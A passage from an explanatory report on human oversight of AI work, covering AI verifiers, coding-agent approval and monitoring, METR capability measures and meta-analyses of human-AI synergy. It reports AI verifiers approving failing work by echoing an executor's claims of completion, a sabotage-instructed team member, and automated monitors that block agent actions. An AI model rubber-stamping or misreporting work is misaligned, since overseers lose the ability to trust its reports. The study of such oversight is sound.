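The contrast between hard and easy tasks is probably exaggerated, though, because the researchers used the same solo scores to sort the tasks and to compare with the teams' scores. If the solo agent has bad luck on a task, it is more likely to land in the "hard" group, where almost any second attempt will look like an improvement. Good luck has the opposite effect in the "easy" group. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo attempts and comparing the teams with a new set would remove this problem.

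### AI approvers that passed failing work

Kim and colleagues compared the Verifiers' verdicts with the script's in a separate experiment that mixed three small models from different companies. The Verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the script's checks and rejected only 6.6% of the work that passed. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of the failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60% and Gemini 3 Flash approved 77%.

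Suppose a team submits 100 pieces of work, of which 20 are good, a share similar to the pass rates in that experiment. These error rates would produce roughly the following results.

| | Verifier approves | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good submissions | 19 | 1 |
| 80 failing submissions | 40 | 40 |

A rejection is strong evidence here that a submission is bad, since 40 of the 41 rejected submissions are. Approval is much weaker evidence of quality, because only 19 of the 59 approved submissions (32%) are good, compared with 20% of all submissions.

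Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the Executor's statement that it had finished. These failures resemble automation bias in people, but the Verifiers were also limited because they could not run tests to settle doubts.

The 49.4% covers only the attempts in which a Verifier gave a verdict. In 942 of 2,025 attempts it gave none, often because of a technical error or a time limit. If a missing verdict counts as not approving the work, the share of failing work that was approved drops to 22.3%. Larger or newer models may also be better at approving work than the three small ones in this experiment.

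### People paired with agents

Kim and colleagues also ran a small study in which 18 people did TeamBench tasks over 40 sessions. Some worked alone, some in teams of three, and some approved the work of an AI Planner and an AI Executor.

| | Person alone | Person with two AI agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
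| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Work approved by the person in charge of checking | No verdict recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |
| Passed every check | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |

People paired with agents typically approved the work and submitted it almost at once. Their approval looks like a formality, and at least some of the approvals were probably wrong, since only four of the 17 results passed every check. The true number of passes could be higher, because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests when they graded the results later.

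The quick approvals did not obviously make the results worse. People working with agents passed about the same share of checks as people working alone, in less than a third of the time. An employer might accept this way of working, provided it doesn't also count the approval as an independent review.

Spending longer did not make the approvers more critical either. The all-human teams took a median of 26 minutes and approved everything, although none of their work passed every check. In surveys, these teams rated the Verifier's role at least as valuable as the others, but Verifiers sent the fewest messages. A minimum reading time meant to prevent careless approval could therefore delay approval without making it more careful.

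These comparisons are very rough. Participants picked their own tasks, so the three groups worked on different ones, and the all-human teams mostly had hard ones. The researchers aimed for at least ten sessions of each kind on each of 20 tasks, or 600 in all. Their analysis plan excludes sessions with AI agents that lasted less than five minutes from comparisons of results, which rules out at least nine of the 17. The study is better evidence of how these 18 people behaved than of which arrangement works best.

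### Shared memory and named approvers

Adding knowledgeable members doesn't help a team that ignores what they know. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four AI models discussed problems and then voted on an answer. On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. They fell short even when told which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. The shop workers who averaged their own forecasts with an algorithm's made a similar mistake. However, compromising also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

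Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to prevent such losses by changing how a team organises itself. One language model, DeepSeek V3.2, played both the AI agent and its simulated human colleagues, with different instructions for each. The study therefore shows how copies of one model work together under different rules, and real people might behave quite differently.

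The teams answered 38 questions about archaeological data, such as in which century copper use first peaked. An AI agent worked alone, with a simulated data specialist, with a simulated researcher, or with both. Kotalwar and colleagues ran 13 combinations of members and rules three times on each question, for a total of 1,482 sessions.

They tested two additions to the basic shared workspace. The first was a shared memory, where the team wrote down before starting who knew what, who was responsible for what and what evidence the answer needed. The second was a rule that certain actions needed a named member's approval. Teams with both additions decided for themselves which actions needed approval and from whom.

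| Average score, from 0 to 1 | With data specialist | With researcher | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic workspace | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Named approvers only | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shared memory and named approvers | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In the basic workspace, the three-member team did worst, scoring below the agent working alone (0.71), even though its members sent more messages than the smaller teams. With shared memory and named approvers, the same team scored 0.76.

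On the copper question, the data specialist in the basic workspace asked the agent for broader evidence, but the agent could answer without waiting for it. The agent used an unsuitable method and answered the 9th century BCE, but the reference answer was the 35th century BCE. In the team with both additions, the specialist's check came before the agent wrote its answer, and the agent redid the calculation.

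The improvement from 0.63 to 0.76 is fairly large, but each average has a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06. The lead of 0.05 over the agent working alone could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish synergy even among simulated colleagues. Another AI model scored the answers, and Kim and colleagues warn that AI judges may be too willing to accept bad work, as their Verifiers were.

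In the three-member teams, naming approvers without adding a shared memory raised the score by only 0.01. An approver who doesn't know what evidence to ask for may have nothing useful to add. With both named approvers and a shared memory, the team sent an average of 18 messages per task instead of six, an increase that real colleagues would notice.

### When approval adds judgement

Whether an approver is useful depends partly on how often the work is bad. Take an approver with the error rates of the TeamBench Verifiers, who stops 50.6% of failing work and 6.6% of good work. If f is the share of work that fails, the approver stops more bad work than good when

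0.506f > 0.066(1 − f),

which means that f must be above about 12%. If only 5% of the work fails, then out of 1,000 submissions this approver stops about 25 bad ones and 63 good ones. The approver may still be worthwhile if failures are very costly. If letting a failure through does ten times as much harm as stopping good work, the approver pays off once about 1.3% of the work fails, not counting the time spent checking.

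As agents improve, an approver whose error rates stay the same becomes less useful unless the remaining failures are serious. People's error rates may also change, because someone who has approved 200 good results in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Approval is most likely to add judgement when the approver has something the agent lacks, such as knowledge of what the customer wants or a way to test the result. The TeamBench Verifiers had the full requirements, which the Executor lacked, but they had to rely on the Executor's tests. A person who sees only the agent's summary is in an even weaker position, because they can catch a summary that doesn't make sense but not one that is plausible and wrong.

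The timing of approval also matters. An approver who sees a finished product can often only accept it or send all of it back, while the approvers in the shared workspace could intervene before a wrong method led to a wrong answer. But Kotalwar and colleagues cite an experiment with an automated research system, also without live participants, in which intervening at selected points worked better than checking every step.

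Some rules don't need an approver. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave AI teams a TeamBench task with a shared limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs without a running count, and in four of five when they could see one. When the system refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. Five runs is a tiny sample, but the last result follows from the design. If a computer can check a rule exactly, it can also enforce it, and people can focus on questions such as whether the work solves the right problem.

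A manager can't tell from an approval rate, or from a count of overrides, whether approval has become a formality. The manager could find out by including some cases with known faults, as with doctors who use AI. Developers who use coding agents every day have another reason to find out, because they have to decide which actions an agent may take without their approval.

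## Coding agents: how approval and the gap change over time

A coding agent carries out a task in many small steps. An agent fixing a bug in a payment system might read twenty files, edit three of them, run the tests and then try to delete a database table that looks unused. A developer can supervise this work by approving each action before the agent takes it, by letting the agent run and interrupting when something looks wrong, or by reviewing only the finished code.

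How a developer oversees the agent matters most when nobody can undo an action. A developer who approves every action can refuse to let the agent delete a database table, and one who is watching may stop the agent in time. One who reviews only the finished code can reject it but can't get the table back.

Approving every action gives the developer the most control in theory, but people who have to click "OK" every few steps tend to stop checking. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls this confirmation fatigue. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Users may be approving requests carelessly, but careful users would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were sensible.

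### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted a turn, the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

| | New users | Experienced users |
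|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise. New users who check each action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when it goes wrong. If so, a manager who looked only at approvals would wrongly conclude that experienced developers had stopped supervising.

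Many interruptions seem to draw on private information. People most often interrupted Claude to correct it or give it technical context it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which lets developers use their judgement without first having to spot a problem. However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments.

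The rise in interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users supervise well. They may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and their turns may also be longer. If their turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than a new user's 5%. The figures for automatic approval have a similar weakness. They cover only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such a keen user may have trusted agents from the start. Above all, the study doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

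People also seem less involved in complex work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks involved a person, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions may have fallen because Claude made fewer mistakes that needed correcting, but the staff were also gaining experience, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

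New models don't seem to explain all of the growing independence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns, the top one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious projects played a part.

### Fewer approvals, and a final review

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked permission only for these would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a developer to read each one carefully.

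That requires software that can detect a dangerous action. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that screens actions so that the developer doesn't have to approve each one. Willison notes that it would still have allowed the action in 11% of cases, but considers it better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

Final review interrupts the developer least, but it can become the slowest part of the job. Human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it in one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three. Even if the agent wrote it instantly, the review would still take two hours, so a company would be tempted to shorten it.

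A shorter review could miss mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have found that work which looks finished can contain such mistakes.

### How METR measures what agents can do alone

How much supervision an agent needs depends partly on what it can do by itself. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR calculates it in four steps:

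1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR records which ones they complete.
3. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes people.
4. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is logistic, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the agent's horizon, such a curve can be written as

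chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 8 hours and k is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. An employer who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of this as a 2-hour agent.

The hours describe how long the task takes a person. The agent itself might finish in twenty minutes.

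The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

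Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

If an agent completes nearly every task in the set, METR has few failures from which to estimate the 50% point. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, small decisions about the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder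 to measure AI performance*, mentions a model whose horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Open-ended tasks would cost even more because a person has to judge the results.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 10 hours might really be about 4 or 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version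 of this analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

### What the horizon leaves out

The time horizon describes AI alone (A). It uses people's times only to measure how long the tasks are, so it doesn't give a capability gap. Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon, meaning it completes half of all 8-hour tasks. The gap is −40 percentage points if experts complete 90% of those tasks, and +10 if they complete only 40%.

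METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work, so the hours on its graph don't transfer directly to a real job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, few limits on resources and no need to deal with other agents. It concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since an agent that couldn't do a clear, self-contained task would be unlikely to manage a vague one.

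OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that the difference can be large. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% point for this work is therefore around two to four hours, far below 27 hours. The success rate also depended on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

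An agent that fails at half its tasks may still be very useful to a developer who can tell which ones, so measuring its usefulness requires human participants.

### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial therefore measured the gain over people alone as time saved instead of accuracy. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

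METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results of both.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have lost time with AI at first and saved time later. But there were only ten of them, and both intervals for the second trial include zero. METR thinks developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

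One reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

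Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining seven is (6 × 10 + 60)/7, or about 17%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. METR never sees how long the missing tasks would have taken, just as bail researchers never see how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

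*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the trial and estimates that AI sped up the submitted tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had predicted that it would save substantial time. Developers were holding back tasks of this kind, so the trial probably underestimated the time saved.

Time had also become harder to record, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several at once. Others said the quality of their code differed depending on whether they had AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

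### Who leads the work at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At the lowest level, AI plays no part. At the fourth, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, it works without people. Anthropic says Claude did not reach the top level in any area it measured. More than 90% of the work was at the fourth level or above, with roughly two thirds of all work at the fourth and about a quarter at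 the fifth.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records may also miss some human influence. If a researcher changes the plan in conversation, a model reading Slack could attribute the change to Claude.

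Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only who leads the work, so a project led by Claude would count towards the 26% even if it turned out badly. The share can also rise without people giving up any work. For example, if staff lead 99 projects and Claude leads one, Claude's share is 1%. If staff keep their 99 and Claude takes on 34 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, its share rises to 26%.

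Results are harder to measure. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In informal polls, staff had put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

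Coding agents can take too many actions for people to approve each one. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made over a billion decisions that month. Approving them at one second each would take about 1,700 full-time employees. Instead, software checks every action, and that month it blocked about 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and people see about 50 of them. At this scale, people mostly use their discretion to decide what the software should block and which cases should reach a person.

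### Comparing people, AI and both over time

METR has since tried a design that avoids some of the problems in its developer trials. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks or be assigned to work without AI. But because everyone used one of the two models, the study doesn't measure the gain over people working alone.

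Another of METR's measures compares the cost of improvements made by people and by AI working alone. METR estimated that volunteers trying to shorten the training of a small language model spent about $2,500 worth of effort on each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models worked on the same problem with budgets of up to $10,000. The best was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300, and some were never cheaper. An organisation could therefore find AI better for small improvements and people better for large ones.

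A full comparison would test people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same kind of task, then repeat the test later with both the old agent and a new one. The table shows invented results.

| Share of tasks completed | First round | Second round, old agent | Second round, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Agent alone | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| Developers with the agent | 70% | 73% | 76% |

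The capability gap went from −20 percentage points to +10. The new agent accounts for 25 points of that change, and the developers' weaker unaided performance accounts for the other 5. Developers' results with the old agent rose by 3 points although the agent hadn't changed, so they have learned to get more out of it. The value of discretion has fallen from 30 points to 11, while synergy has barely changed, from 10 to 11. A company that tested only the new agent in the second round couldn't have told how much of the improvement in results came from better AI and how much from better use of it.

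The organisers would have to choose the tasks themselves, before anyone knows who will have AI, and count unfinished tasks as failures. Graders shouldn't know who or what wrote the code. The organisers should also record a developer's active time separately from the time an agent runs. To compare ways of supervising, they could randomly assign the developers with agents to approval, interruption or final review.

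Each round would have to be short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a year-long trial would mix very different agents. The replication games had this problem on a smaller scale, because ChatGPT changed between events. Short sessions would also make it easier to recruit developers for the group without AI, and METR is considering both shorter experiments and higher pay. If developers still refused to work without AI, the organisers could compare agents alone with agents under supervision. This would measure the value of discretion, but not whether the developers were losing the ability to work without AI.

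## What the experiments show when pooled

Researchers use a meta-analysis to combine the results of many experiments and look for reasons they differ. In the best-known one on people working with AI, published in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues examined when the two together do better than either alone.

### How experiments qualified

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments. To qualify, a study had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Neither the replication games nor the Swedish breast-screening trial would have met this strict requirement.

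The 106 experiments gave 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of a task or display. Some measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g before averaging them. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far individual scores typically lie from the average), with a small correction for small samples. If people average 70 points alone and 76 with AI, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

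An effect size can't be converted back into percentage points without the standard deviation. The same 6-point gain would have a g of only 0.3 in a group whose scores had a standard deviation of 20.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two.

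The gain over people working alone may be exaggerated. Less precise studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy. They estimated that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

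### Results by task and by who was better alone

| Group of experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "truthful" or "deceptive". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in synergy between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but only 34 of the effect sizes came from creation tasks, too few to establish that synergy is positive in those tasks.

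Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the work is divided. Someone who writes a report with AI can supply the main idea and leave the routine passages to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average synergy was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results the true value could easily be negative.

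Comparing the experiments by who did better alone is more useful for deciding whether to keep discretion. When the AI is better alone, synergy is T − A, which is also the value of discretion if the AI's answer would otherwise stand. It averaged −0.54, so results in these experiments would generally have been better if people had just accepted the AI's answers. When people are better alone, synergy is T − H, which averaged 0.46. The value of discretion, T − A, was even higher in these experiments because the AI alone did worse than people. A manager who knows only whether people or the AI do better alone can therefore make a reasonable first guess about whether people should have the last word.

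This pattern includes positive synergy, which couldn't occur if teams always scored somewhere between the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The hotel-review and bird experiments fit this explanation, since the AI was equally accurate in both and only people's skill differed.

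The two averages don't show how large the AI's lead has to be before discretion stops helping the team. The estimate of synergy is also biased slightly downwards when people and AI are closely matched. Suppose people, the AI and the team all have a true accuracy of 70%, but in one experiment people happen to score 72% and the AI 69%. The analysis compares the team with the higher score, so a team that scores 70% appears to have lost 2 points.

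Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference to synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might put less effort into studying these features.

### Explanations with and without feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same 74 papers. Its main finding is that explanations may matter after all, but mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

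The studies gave people little chance to learn, since the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases. Of the 10 papers that provided feedback, only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

| Group of experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
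| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In experiments that gave explanations without feedback, synergy was clearly negative. In those that gave both, the estimate is positive, but its credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model) includes zero, so positive synergy isn't established. The evidence for a difference between these two groups of experiments is stronger. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.60 (credible interval 0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that it is above zero. Among experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

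Combining explanations with feedback might work because users can learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Suppose an AI identifies leaves and highlights the part of the picture it relied on. A user who gets feedback might notice after twenty leaves that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the stem, and start overriding those answers. Without feedback, the highlight mainly makes each answer look better supported.

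However, no study varied feedback, and the studies that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways. A handful of papers gave both feedback and explanations, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, judging beer reviews and classifying pictures of leaves, according to the supplement to an earlier version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026). If those researchers happened to choose tasks on which people did relatively well, synergy would look higher with feedback even if the feedback had no effect.

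Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding each factor from the 2024 analysis to their model, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. That makes the finding more credible, but it doesn't account for several factors acting together or for unrecorded ones. They say experiments that vary feedback directly are needed.

Some workplaces can provide feedback much more easily than others. A vending-machine company knows within days whether a product sold out. A bail judge might wait months, and gets no feedback on defendants who stay in jail. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback helps little when it is late or unreliable. Employers who can't give timely, reliable feedback could still train people on old cases with known answers.

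### Objections to synergy as the yardstick

Where the AI may not decide alone, the gain over people alone is arguably a more useful measure than synergy. The two can differ in sign: in the experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone, synergy averaged −0.54, but the gain over people alone averaged 0.74. So a strong AI is especially worth having as an adviser where a person has to decide. Those responsible for that rule may still want to measure synergy, because a negative figure shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person to decide.

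Another objection is that an average hides rare, serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Five are disasters that do 100 units of damage each, and the rest do 1 unit each, for a total of 545. When people may override the AI, there are 70 errors but only one disaster, for a total of 169. Synergy measured by accuracy is −2 percentage points, although overriding has cut the damage by more than two thirds. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the damage they do, which answers the objection if someone can estimate that damage. But people don't automatically catch the worst errors, so an organisation that keeps discretion for this reason should check whether its people do.

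Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team may beat both the person and the AI on average while doing worse for a particular group of the people it makes decisions about. They add that synergy can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the AI for the current patient. They would therefore treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with others such as whether the results hold up after the AI is updated.

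Another objection to the 2024 analysis is that its experiments are unlike current work. According to the reanalysis, all 370 effect sizes came from artificial settings, and 332 came from experiments with a single session. Only two came from experiments where the AI's choice took effect unless a person vetoed it. In almost all the others, the AI only gave advice. The pooled results are therefore much better evidence about advice than about the power to override a system that already makes the decisions. The retail experiments are more informative about the power to override.

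The AI systems in these experiments were also old. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction. This might have meant that synergy was improving as AI improved.

The newer evidence doesn't support that hope. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Almost none of its 420 papers were in the 2024 analysis. As of October 2026, it puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments brings synergy to −0.20, still clearly negative.

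This is a good but incomplete reply to the complaint about older systems. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and review is slow enough that many of the models in them are probably well behind current ones. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. The analysis doesn't address the complaint about short tasks, because its estimates don't measure how people's skills change over months of use.

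AutoAnalysis also found higher synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), which strengthens the case for dividing the work. Like the result on feedback, this finding comes from comparing different studies.

### Choosing between separate answers

Rishub Jain and several groups of colleagues have tested ways to make better use of people's judgement, to improve how AI systems are checked. Checking gets harder as the systems' work gets longer and more complex.

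One method is to collect a person's answer and the AI's answer separately, then use a rule to choose between them. The simplest rule uses the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and the person's answer otherwise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on fact-checking and found that it worked better than relying on either people or AI alone.

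Two larger studies then tested whether this holds for other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini and tasks ranging from answering graduate-level science questions to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini and focused on tasks relevant to safety, such as noticing that an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Both studies recruited members of the public online and generally took the most common answer among three people.

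| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right and AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| If a perfect rule chose between them | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Rules they actually tested | 69.3% at best | On average, 0.3 points below the better of people and AI |

A perfect rule for choosing between human and AI answers would be right whenever either was right. In the study with Sonnet, this rule would score almost 13 points higher than the AI alone, because people correctly answered some questions that Sonnet missed. A perfect choice between people and either AI would also be right more often than a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini, which tended to fail on the same questions.

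The rules Xu and colleagues tested captured almost none of this. Their 0.4-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance. They report that in the earlier fact-checking study, people scored 80.6%, the AI 87.7% and the combination 89.3%, so even there the combination beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI or the person was right, because an AI is often unsure about questions that people also find hard. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was among the least confident, it got 37.7% right, while individual participants got only 28.4%. A useful rule has to predict who is right, including when the AI is confident but wrong. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

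### Helping people before they answer

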